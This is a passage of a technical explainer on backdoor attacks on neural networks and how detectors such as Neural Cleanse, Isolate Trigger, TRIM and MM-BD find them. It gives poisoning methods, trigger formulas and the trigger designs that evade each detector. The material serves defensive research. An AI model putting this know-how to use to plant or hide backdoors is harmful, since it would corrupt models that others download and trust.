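# Detecting neural network backdoors from trigger signatures: how MM-BD, ODSCAN and related defences work and where they fail

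## Backdoors, triggers and the traces that detectors look for

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's answers fit a large set of examples. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in the network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker in a photograph, a word in a sentence, or a faint pattern spread over a whole image. On other inputs the network works as it should, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Many security researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

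Most methods for finding backdoors depend on a measurable trace that the trigger leaves in the model or its outputs. These methods can work well when the trace is present, but they may miss a backdoor whose trigger leaves none, whether by the attacker's design or by luck.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the original patch attack in *BadNets*. They used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They copied training photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs, relabelled those signs as speed-limit signs and trained the network on the enlarged set. Altering or adding training examples in this way is called data poisoning. The network still learned its normal task from the unaltered photographs, but it also learned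 to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

Stop signs are the source class here, the class whose inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Speed-limit signs are the target class, the answer that the backdoor produces. A backdoor can have one source class or many, up to every class except the target. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the standard measures of an attack:

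poisoning rate = poisoned training examples / all training examples

clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate (ASR) = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ]

In these formulas, f(x) is the model's predicted class for a test input x, y is the correct class, T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and t is the target class. If the backdoor applies only to certain source classes, the test inputs for the ASR have to come from those classes.

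Gu and colleagues' backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. A buyer could hardly have noticed the 0.7-point difference, having no clean network to compare it with. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

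The patch attack can succeed with far less poisoned data. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) repeated it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With 0.3% of the images poisoned, or about 150, the ASR was 100% and the clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as the unpoisoned network's.

Anyone inspecting the training data might still notice stop signs with the wrong label. A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only examples that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct.

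### Ways of putting a trigger into an input

To a computer an image x is a grid of pixel values, here between 0 and 1. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, write the three common ways of making a triggered image x′ as follows:

patch replacement: x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u

additive perturbation: x′ = [x + v]_c

blending: x′ = (1 − α·m) ⊙ x + α·m ⊙ u

The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, u is the trigger's pattern, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In the additive formula, v is a small change to the pixel values, and the bracket with subscript c clips the result to the permitted range. The blending factor α lies between 0 and 1.

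If a dark pixel has the value 0.2 and a white trigger has the value 1, patch replacement changes the pixel to 1. Blending with α = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, and adding a perturbation of 0.02 to the original pixel gives 0.22. A patch covers few pixels but may change them completely, whereas an additive pattern can change every pixel very slightly. A search for a small mask therefore suits patches but may miss a faint pattern across the whole image.

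Other triggers do not fit these formulas. A warping trigger bends the image slightly instead of painting over it. With an input-specific trigger, a second network generates a different pattern for each image. A semantic trigger is something actually in the scene, such as a red car or a pair of glasses, so the attacker can leave the images alone and change only their labels.

In text, the trigger is usually a word or short phrase. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, give the example "mercury laboratory thermometer", from a series of detection contests that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran over several years. The contests also included colour filters over the entire image, such as a sepia tone, which the organisers called Instagram triggers. Some of the patch triggers in the contests worked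 only in one colour or in one part of the image.

### The defender's position

The person who needs to find a backdoor often did not train the model. Because training is expensive, many users download a finished network and adapt it, which may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored network on Swedish traffic signs, the new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger sticker. The same sticker lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in a network without a backdoor.

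TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations get models from vendors and public repositories and rarely see the training data. Wang and colleagues describe such a defender as having the model, including its weights, and perhaps a small set of clean examples that she collected herself. She has no training data or description of the trigger, and she does not know whether the model was attacked. She also has no clean model for the same task, because if she did, she would simply use it.

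Post-training detection means deciding, under these conditions, whether a finished model has a backdoor. It gives one verdict per model, ideally before anyone relies on the model. Test-time detection runs while the model is in use and gives a verdict on each input. Its great advantage is that an attacker who uses the backdoor has to send the trigger through the detector, whereas a post-training detector may have no real example of the trigger to work from. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also lists defences that filter the data before training or change the training procedure, but someone who has downloaded a finished model cannot use those.

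Mitigation means weakening or removing a backdoor, for instance by cutting out suspicious neurons or training the model further. It can be applied without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, it always lowers clean accuracy, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor, and it does not guarantee that all of the hidden behaviour is gone. TrojAI scored mitigation by multiplying the share of the ASR that a method removed by the share of the accuracy that it kept. A method that cuts the ASR from 100% to 20% while accuracy falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

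### Four places for a trace

A trigger signature is a measurable trace that a trigger leaves and a detector relies on. It can appear in the model's inputs, outputs, internal features or weights.

The trace in the input is the trigger itself, if it has a recognisable property, such as being very small or being an odd word. The defender does not have the trigger, but can use trigger inversion, which searches by optimisation for a pattern that would act as a trigger in the model. Neural Cleanse does this for image classifiers and looks for an unusually small pattern. ODSCAN recovers patch triggers from object detectors, which locate several objects in one image.

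The trace in the outputs is a distortion of the model's class scores. MM-BD, Wang and colleagues' method, looks for one class in which the model can be abnormally confident, without needing to know what the trigger looks like.

Internal features are the values that a network computes between input and answer. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network that became active only when the sticker was present. The weights can also show statistical oddities, which can be found without running the model. TrojAI teams computed summaries of the weights and trained a classifier on them to tell clean models from backdoored ones. This worked best on small models, and where the teams had a reference set of models already known to be clean or backdoored.

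A backdoor can be easy to see in one of these places and hard to see in another. Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks in the input, the features and the weights, but did not treat the outputs as a separate place. They summed up the size of the traces roughly as follows.

| Kind of attack | Input | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch or blended pattern | low to mixed | high | high |
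| Nearly invisible, such as warping | low | mixed | mixed to high |
| Designed to hide in the features | mixed | low | mixed |
| Clean-label | high | low to mixed | low |
| Attacker controls training or edits the model | mixed | high | mixed to high |

No row is low in every column, which is encouraging for defenders, but less so than it looks. Most of these measurements compare triggered inputs with clean ones, which requires knowing the trigger. A defender who has only the model may not be able to find a trace that exists. Some attacks also appear to leave little trace because they failed. One patch attack designed to hide in the features had an ASR of about 3% on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class version of the same benchmark, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

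### Why repetition leaves a trace

The yellow square is the same every time, whereas photographs of birds differ in species, angle and light, and a network has to find what they have in common. Wang and colleagues argue that this sameness lets a few poisoned examples override everything else in the picture and also makes the network overfit, responding to the repeated pattern far more strongly than it needs to. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) relates this shortcut from one pattern to one result to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to pick up the simplest features that predict the answer.

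The shortcut is often visible during training. Wu and colleagues tracked the error on poisoned and clean examples separately, and in most cases it fell much faster on the poisoned ones. They attribute this to poisoned examples all pushing the weights towards the same class, so that their updates reinforce each other, while clean examples push towards many classes. However, the network learned small BadNets patches more slowly than clean examples, probably because the random image augmentation routinely used in training disrupted such small patches. The final ASR was still high, so a backdoor can succeed without being learned quickly.

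Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, show in a very small model how poison can create a part that a clean model lacks. The model chooses between two classes by the sign of

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term responds to how far the input lies along one direction u, and β sets its strength. When the data are two symmetrical clouds of points, one for each class, the best fit has β = 0 and the squared term does nothing. Now let an attacker shift a small fraction π of the source class along a trigger direction and relabel those points. If u lines up with the trigger, and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the best fit becomes approximately

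β ≈ −π · A² · (1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²))

S is the strength of the real difference between the classes and A is the size of the trigger, both in units of the ordinary variation within a class. With π = 0.01, A = 2 and S = 1.5, β is about −0.034, which is small, but it was exactly zero in the clean model. Because β is negative, an input far along u is pushed towards the target class, so the poisoning has created a trigger detector inside the model. A single artificial neuron is much simpler than a traffic-sign network, but the result resembles the dedicated neurons that Gu and colleagues saw.

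In larger networks, too, patterns other than the attacker's trigger can activate the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the backdoor as a region in the space of internal features, where any input gets the target label. The attacker's trigger moves inputs into this region, and other patterns can cause a similar shift. Trigger inversion may therefore correctly detect a backdoor even if the pattern it returns looks nothing like the attacker's.

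### When the trace is missing, and when there is no attacker

Detectors test for a trace and infer the backdoor from it. A method that expects the trigger to occupy a small, compact patch of the image can miss a sepia filter, so finding no patch does not show that the model is clean. Wang and colleagues note that post-training detectors in general may fail when the attacker embeds the trigger differently than the detector assumes. Abbasi and colleagues find the same pattern across the literature, where many trigger-recovery tools handle reusable patches but struggle with input-specific triggers.

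Detectors can also raise false alarms on models that nobody attacked. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the network may learn to associate grass with cows, and grass then works much like a trigger although nobody planted it. A pattern that acts as a trigger in a model nobody attacked is called an intrinsic backdoor. False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and Reese and colleagues report that many were ordinary classification errors that the detectors had mistaken for backdoors.

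Any test of a detector has to count both missed backdoors and false alarms. Suppose a detector gives four backdoored models the suspicion scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean models 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An alarm threshold of 0.35 catches all four backdoored models but flags one of the four clean ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 cuts the false positive rate to zero but misses one backdoored model.

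ROC-AUC doesn't require a threshold. Each backdoored model is paired with each clean one, and ROC-AUC is the share of pairs in which the backdoored model has the higher score. Here there are 16 pairs, and only one is in the wrong order, with the backdoored model at 0.4 and the clean one at 0.6, so the ROC-AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. TrojAI at first ranked entries by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Teams spent much of their time adjusting their stated probabilities, so the organisers made ROC-AUC the main measure.

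A detector with a good ROC-AUC can still raise many false alarms when backdoors are rare. About half of the models in TrojAI's test collections had backdoors, and the share in a public repository is presumably much lower. If 10 models in 1,000 have backdoors, a detector that catches all 10 with a false positive rate of 5% will also flag about 50 clean models, so only about one alarm in six will be real.

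## Neural Cleanse: searching for an unusually small trigger

Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor by measuring how much of an image has to change before a model puts every image into one particular class. In a clean model, this takes a large change for any class, but in a model with a patch backdoor, changing a few pixels is enough for the target class, because the model learned to associate the patch with that class during training. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced one of the first general methods for detecting backdoors after training, and later detectors, including MM-BD, use it as a baseline.

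They state the idea as an inequality. If T is the trigger for target class t, and δ(i) is the smallest change that moves all inputs into class i, then

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i

The left half is almost true by definition. The trigger itself moves all inputs into class t, so the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the trigger. The right half is an assumption about the attacker's choice of trigger, and most of the method's failures occur when that assumption is wrong.

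### Searching for a mask and a pattern

The defender treats each class in turn as the possible target and searches for the best patch, described as before by a mask m and a pattern, here called Δ. The mask's values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that an optimiser can adjust them in small steps. With A(x, m, Δ) standing for the image x with this patch applied, the search is

minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(y_t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|, for x in X

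X is the defender's set of clean images, y_t is the class under examination, and f gives the model's prediction. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, which is small when the model assigns y_t a high probability. The size |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, or the sum of its values, so a solid patch of 4 × 4 pixels has size 16. The weight λ sets how strongly mask size is penalized.

The program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the clean images to y_t. It therefore finds a working pattern for every class, backdoored or not. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) shows this on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Neural Cleanse's patterns had an ASR of 99.6% in the clean case and 99.3% to 99.5% under four attacks. Only the size of the mask can reveal a backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that this is a search for the smallest adversarial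 patch, a sticker that can fool even a clean model. The method works if triggers are small and the patches that fool clean models have to be large.

Running one search per class is slow when there are many classes. For a model that recognised 1,283 faces, each search took 14.6 seconds and the whole scan took 5.2 hours. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only the 100 most suspicious and 100 random ones for comparison.

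### Deciding that a mask is too small

The defender now has one mask size per class and needs to know whether the smallest is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse measures the spread of the sizes using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the sizes' distances from their own median. A single extreme value hardly affects the MAD, whereas it would inflate a standard deviation.

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

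The factor 1.4826 scales the MAD to match a standard deviation, assuming the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. An ordinary class would then have an index above 2 less than 5% of the time. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

A ten-class model might, for example, have mask sizes of 20, 84, 90, 94, 98, 102, 105, 110, 113 and 120. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 16, 10, 6, 2, 2, 5, 10, 13 and 20, and their median is 10. The smallest mask has an index of 80 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.4, so the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor and that this class is its target. The mask of size 84 has an index of 1.1. If the smallest mask had measured 75, its index would have been 1.7 and the defender would not have flagged the model.

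### The original experiments

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models and clean versions of each. Four had BadNets backdoors triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image. These models recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two were face recognisers from the earlier Trojan Attack study, with triggers that were tailored to particular neurons and covered 7% of the image.

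The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. The method identified the right target class every time, but it also flagged 23 non-target classes in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square.

| Model | Classes | Trigger size | Recovered size | ASR before and after repair | Clean accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12 | 99.9% → 0.6% | 98.5% → 97.7% |
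| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 15 | 97.4% → 0.1% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 97.2% → 6.7% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171 | 97.0% → 6.1% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 99.9% → 3.7% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 97.6% → 0.0% | 71.4% → 78.8% |

In the BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the attacker's square and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere and was less than a sixth of the size of the attacker's trigger. Every recovered trigger still had an attack success rate above 97.5%.

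The recovered trigger also helped to filter inputs. It strongly activated a small group of neurons in the second-to-last layer, and the filter rejected any input that strongly activated the same neurons. At a setting that rejected 5% of clean images, the filter missed under 2% of triggered images in the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

Pruning, or switching off the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger, cut the ASR below 1% in all four BadNets models and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points. In Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who could test only with the recovered trigger would have thought the repair was nearly complete.

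The repair in the table is unlearning, which worked better. The researchers took a tenth of the original training data (all of it for PubFig), pasted the recovered trigger onto a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels and trained the model for one more pass. In the BadNets models, the same training without the trigger left the ASR above 93%, so the improvement in those models came from the recovered trigger. Someone who has downloaded only the model would need to collect their own images to do this.

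### Five assumptions about the trigger

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, fixed, shared by all inputs, effective from every source class, and aimed at one of only a few target classes.

A large patch violates the assumption that the trigger is small. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic signs, the recovered mask grew with it. Once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the mask no longer stood out from those of clean classes. The limit depends on how large the clean classes' masks are, and was 18% of the image for MNIST and 39% for YouTube Face.

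A faint pattern over the whole image also counts as large, even if nobody can see it. Blending a pattern into every pixel of a 32 × 32 image with a mask value of 0.1 gives |m| = 102, over six times the size of a solid 4 × 4 patch. The penalty steers the search away from the attacker's pattern and towards an ordinary patch, which is no smaller for the target class than for any other. *Checkerboard* (2026) measured anomaly indices for a faint image-wide trigger of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on IN-100 (a hundred-class image set), both far below 2.

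A trigger is "fixed" if a single set of pixel values can reproduce it. Neural Cleanse can still work when such a trigger appears in several positions. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine identical squares in nine positions, all with the same target class. One run found only one of them, but three rounds of detection and repair brought the ASR of all nine below 5%. A warping trigger is harder to detect because it moves pixels around, so the resulting colours depend on the picture underneath. A semantic trigger such as a red car has a different outline in every photograph. No single Δ can reproduce either kind, so the optimiser finds a general-purpose patch of normal size instead. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) lists warping and blending among the triggers that Neural Cleanse can miss.

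The models in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) passed the test easily because their trigger varied from image to image. The search can only return a single small pattern that activates the backdoor on all the clean images, and these models had no such pattern.

A backdoor limited to certain source classes causes a similar problem. If only stop signs respond to the trigger, the mask has to grow until it also sends all the other signs to the target class, which is about as hard as in a clean model. Wang, Yao and colleagues ran a separate search for each pair of source and target classes and found a single-pair backdoor in MNIST. But ten classes make 90 pairs, and the 1,283 face classes make more than 1.6 million. They proposed a faster way of dividing up the search and left its evaluation to later work.

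When many classes are targets, the outlier test fails even though the search still finds the triggers. If five of the ten invented masks above measured 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, the median would drop to 65 and the smallest mask's index to 0.7. In the traffic-sign model, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), an attack that made every CIFAR-10 class a target gave a highest index of 1.65, compared with 1.32 for a clean model. The recovered triggers can still be used to remove the backdoors. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted a backdoor in every traffic-sign class, then applied unlearning to all the classes without waiting for the test to flag any, and the average ASR fell to 2.8%.

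The 99% requirement also assumes that the backdoor is reliable. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found that when a trigger works only some of the time, the target class's mask is no longer abnormally small, although the model still responds to the trigger. This is probably because a small patch can no longer reach 99% by itself, so the search has to add pixels.

### Failures on ordinary patches

Neural Cleanse can fail even with the kind of trigger it was designed for. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) used a small fixed patch that covered 3.5% of the image and worked from every source class. They planted it in four network designs with 19 to 152 layers, on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and its ASR was above 99% in all eight cases. Neural Cleanse distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one in only one case,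 the shallowest network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two cases and neither in the other five. The researchers suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the patch harder to recover.

They also proved that the test can never flag a model with only two classes. Two mask sizes are always equally far from their median, so the MAD equals that distance and the index is 1/1.4826, or about 0.67.

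Other researchers also had trouble with Neural Cleanse. *TABOR* (2019) reports that it often missed patches when their size, shape or position changed, and that it flagged a clean model. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020), Neural Cleanse had a ROC-AUC of 0.70 on digit models and between 0.50 and 0.63 on models from the early TrojAI rounds, some of which had filter triggers. The original study's six successes out of six clearly came from a favourable sample.

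Trigger inversion nevertheless became arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, according to Reese and colleagues, because several teams improved the search. K-Arm keeps working on whichever class's mask is shrinking fastest instead of scanning the classes in a fixed order. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier methods, including Neural Cleanse. Ex-Ray handles intrinsic backdoors by checking whether a recovered trigger relies on the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes. If it does, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. This check raised Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%. FeatureRE searches for a trace in the internal features as well as the pixels, so it can detect warping, and it reached a detection accuracy of 93%. UNICORN also searches for how the trigger alters the image. Its recovered triggers had an average ASR of 95.6%, but the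 clean CLIP models show that a high ASR alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. Object detectors and language models needed their own search methods.

### Isolate Trigger

In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced a defence against backdoors designed to escape inversion. They noticed that when Neural Cleanse searches a face recogniser for a trigger, it tends to produce an image of the target person's face. The real features of the class obscure the trigger, and some newer attacks make this more likely by placing the trigger on top of those features.

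Their first stage, called Steps, pushes each clean image away from its own class, rather than towards a target class, and records which class it lands in. In a backdoored model, images should land in the target class unusually quickly and often. For each source class, a clustering algorithm labels the possible destination classes as ordinary or suspicious. Steps needs one search per image instead of one per class, so on the PubFig faces it took 0.5 seconds per image, compared with 250 for Neural Cleanse.

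The second step looks for the trigger's position. It needs a clean reference model f_s, which the defender trains on her own clean data. If x_i is the image x with a disturbance at position i, the method computes

E_i = ‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖ − ‖f_s(x) − f_s(x_i)‖

The method measures how much more the suspect model reacts to the disturbance than the reference model does. It keeps a middle band of these values as a mask and searches for the trigger again inside that mask. It uses a middle band because of Sun and colleagues' theory that a network reacts most to the features it trained on longest, less to the trigger, and least to noise. This step took 541 seconds per face image, so it runs only on the classes Steps has flagged.

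Isolate Trigger improved most on Neural Cleanse when the trigger was a faint striped pattern across the whole image. Neural Cleanse found 11% of the backdoored classes on MNIST and 10% on GTSRB, while Isolate Trigger found 99% and 83%. For a face recogniser with a smile as the trigger, Neural Cleanse found 72% and Isolate Trigger 99%. Neural Cleanse found 95% for CASSOCK, an attack that lays the trigger over the source's own features. This result gives little support to the claim that such attacks defeat older defences. Unlearning with the recovered triggers reduced the ASR to 2.6% or less in all seven tests, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point at worst.

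The reference model is the hardest requirement to meet. A defender who could train a good clean model for the task would have little need for the suspect one, so the method is practical only if a much weaker reference is enough. The middle band also assumes that the model learned the trigger in far fewer training passes than its normal task. This fits a backdoor added to a finished network, but the assumption might not hold for a model trained on poisoned data from the start. The attacks in the test were built to beat earlier defences, so the test gives little evidence of how well Isolate Trigger would work against an adaptive attacker who knows about it.

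False alarms are another concern. When Sun and colleagues ran the method on clean models, it recovered patterns that sent 74% to 90% of images to one class. They treat these patterns as intrinsic backdoors worth repairing, and the repair cut the ASR below 0.3%. But the accuracy figures count classes within backdoored models, so they do not show how often the method would flag a clean model.

### Removing suspicious regions from the input

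*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) does not use inversion. Its method, TRIM, works at test time and needs only the model's predictions, with no weights, training data or clean images. TRIM splits the incoming image into regions with a segmentation model and ignores any region larger than a quarter of the image, which is probably the main object or the background. It then replaces each remaining region in turn with plausible content and reruns the classifier. If the prediction changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it repaints all the suspicious regions of the original image together and returns the prediction for the result.

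Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM lowered the average ASR from 97.9% to 3.8%, and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the ASR fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. TRIM also lowered the ASR to 2.0% for a trigger made of several scattered pieces and to 5.1% for one made of realistic objects that differed between images. Input-specific triggers were the hardest, with an ASR of 16.3% after the defence.

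These tests don't fully support the claim in the paper's title. All the triggers in the main comparison, including the blended one, measured 3 × 3 pixels. The striped pattern that defeated Neural Cleanse has no small region to remove, and the size limit can keep a trigger covering more than a quarter of the image from being inspected. TRIM can also miss two triggers in one image if either alone is enough to maintain the wrong prediction, because removing one at a time then leaves the prediction unchanged.

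Speed and tuning also limit TRIM's use. Repainting one region of a large photograph with a diffusion model takes about 5.9 seconds. TRIM stores its results for regions it has already checked, and after 1,000 ImageNet-10 images it had to repaint only 28% of the candidates. Its accuracy depends heavily on the settings. In one test, raising the share of candidate regions it could repaint from 0.15 to 0.50 lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose the quarter-image limit by comparing the remaining ASR at different limits. That comparison requires triggered images, which a defender in TRIM's own setting does not have.

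## MM-BD: detecting a backdoor from one class's excess confidence

MM-BD (maximum-margin-based backdoor detection) searches for a class in which the model can become far more confident than in any other. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like.

Its measure of confidence is the margin, which is a class's logit minus the largest logit of any other class. If a model gives an image the logits 12 for "stop", 7 for "speed limit" and 3 for "warning", the margin of "stop" is 5. The maximum margin statistic of class c is the largest margin that the class can reach on any input at all, including images that look like nothing in particular:

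r_c = max over x of [ g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x) ]

Here g_c(x) is the logit of class c, and x ranges over every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. In a backdoored model with target class t, Wang and colleagues expect to find

r_t ≫ r_c for every other class c

Probabilities would be much less useful here because they level off near 1. Logit leads of 20 and 60 both give probabilities that round to 1, but the logits still show the difference.

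### Boosting and suppression

The large margin comes from the overfitting that a repeated trigger causes. According to Wang and colleagues, this overfitting widens the margin by making neurons that support the target class abnormally active, which raises that class's logit, and by suppressing the logits of all the other classes.

They illustrated suppression with two CIFAR-10 models, one clean and one with a backdoor whose target class was "deer". For each model, they searched for the image that maximised the deer logit. Although the search objective did not include the other nine logits, these came out much lower in the backdoored model than in the clean one. A detector that used only the target's logit would miss this suppression.

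For each class, MM-BD maximises the margin directly instead of finding the image with the highest logit and then computing its margin. The second approach can cause false alarms. In a clean model trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, the image with the highest logit for "plunger" also had a high logit for "drumstick", probably because the two objects look alike, so the margin was small. Many classes have a similar lookalike, and the few that have none would stand out and be wrongly flagged. Maximising the margin avoids this by giving most classes a reasonably large value.

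Wang and colleagues also built a two-dimensional problem with three classes and 500 training points in each. They poisoned the data with 10 points in one version and 100 in another, with class 3 as the target in both. Both networks classified about 91% of clean points correctly, and the ASR was 92% with 10 poisoned points and 99% with 100. The researchers plotted each class's margin across the plane and found an abnormally high peak for class 3 in both versions, which was more obvious with 100 poisoned points. Adding more poison to make a backdoor more reliable may therefore also make it easier to detect.

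### A lower bound in a linear model

The MM-BD paper supports this reasoning with a short derivation for a linear classifier, in which each class c has one weight per pixel and the logit is g_c(x) = w_c · x. The derivation assumes that the trained model classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least τ.

Suppose the attacker adds a trigger v to an image x_s from source class s and labels the result as target class t. The model has learned this example too, so the target class must lead the source class by at least τ:

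(w_t − w_s) · (x_s + v) ≥ τ

On the same image without the trigger, the source class must lead by at least τ:

(w_s − w_t) · x_s ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities cancels the image and leaves only the trigger:

(w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to overcome the source class's lead and then create one for the target class. If τ is 3 and "stop" leads "speed limit" by 4 on a clean stop sign, the trigger must shift the difference by at least 7. An ordinary training example only needs a margin of 3.

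This falls short of proving that the target class will stand out. Deep networks are not linear, so a trigger's effect can depend on the image it is applied to. Even in a linear model, v is the same for every image only if the trigger is additive. A patch replaces the original pixels, so the change it makes depends on what those pixels were.

The bound also covers only the target's lead over the source class, while the maximum margin statistic measures a class's lead over all the others. If the attacker poisoned images from all the other classes, the derivation applies to each of them, and v gives the target a lead of 2τ over them all. But with a single source class, a third class could respond to the trigger almost as strongly as the target does.

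The largest gap in the derivation is that it compares lower bounds. Every training image has a margin of at least τ, but a clean class may reach a margin far above 2τ on some strange input that no training set contains. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the target class has the largest maximum margin.

### Searching for the maximum margin

To estimate r_c, the defender starts from an image of random pixel values and uses gradient ascent to raise the margin of class c. At each step, she computes how the margin changes with each pixel and moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. She then resets any pixel below 0 to 0 and any pixel above 1 to 1, which is called projection. She stops when a step changes the margin by less than 0.001%.

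Gradient ascent can stop on a minor peak and miss a higher one, so Wang and colleagues ran it from 30 random starts for each class and kept the largest margin. A ten-class model requires 300 searches, but each adjusts only one image.

The defender needs the model's weights to compute the gradients, but no clean images. Because the search uses no source-class images, a backdoor with only one source class does not hamper MM-BD the way it hampers Neural Cleanse. However, MM-BD identifies only the target class and does not recover a trigger that the defender could use to filter inputs or unlearn the backdoor.

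### Testing whether the largest margin is an outlier

The defender now has one maximum margin for each of the K classes. She sets aside the largest, r_max, and fits a Gamma distribution to the rest. This is a family of curves for positive quantities, usually with a longer tail on the right. The fitted curve, called the null distribution, describes how large the margins of ordinary classes tend to be. She then computes a p-value:

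pv = 1 − H0(r_max)^(K−1)

H0(r_max) is the share of the fitted distribution below r_max. The exponent corrects for the defender having picked the largest value, since a margin that only one ordinary class in fifty would exceed is not very surprising as the largest of ten. If pv is below 0.05, she concludes that the model has a backdoor and that the class with the largest margin is its target.

Take a ten-class model in which the nine smaller margins average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. About 99.9% of a Gamma distribution with this mean and spread lies below 67. If the largest margin is 67, then

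pv = 1 − 0.999^9 ≈ 0.009

and the defender reports a backdoor. About 98% of the distribution lies below 61, so a largest margin of 61 gives

pv = 1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 0.17

and she does not. With ten classes, H0(r_max) has to exceed about 0.994 for a detection. With 200 classes it has to exceed about 0.9997, because the largest of so many ordinary values will usually be fairly high.

Nine values are few for estimating the tail of a distribution. In a clean model, leaving out the largest value also makes the fitted curve somewhat too narrow, which probably adds to the false alarms. With two classes, only one value remains, which is not enough to estimate a spread.

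### The main tests

Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the German traffic signs of GTSRB, using five trigger patterns:

- a chessboard pattern that brightens every other pixel of the image by 3/255, or about 1%
- one pixel brightened by 75/255, or about 29%
- a patch of random noise, measuring 3 × 3 pixels (5 × 5 on TinyImageNet)
- a 3 × 3 patch of a single colour
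- a 3 × 3 noise patch blended into the image with α = 0.2

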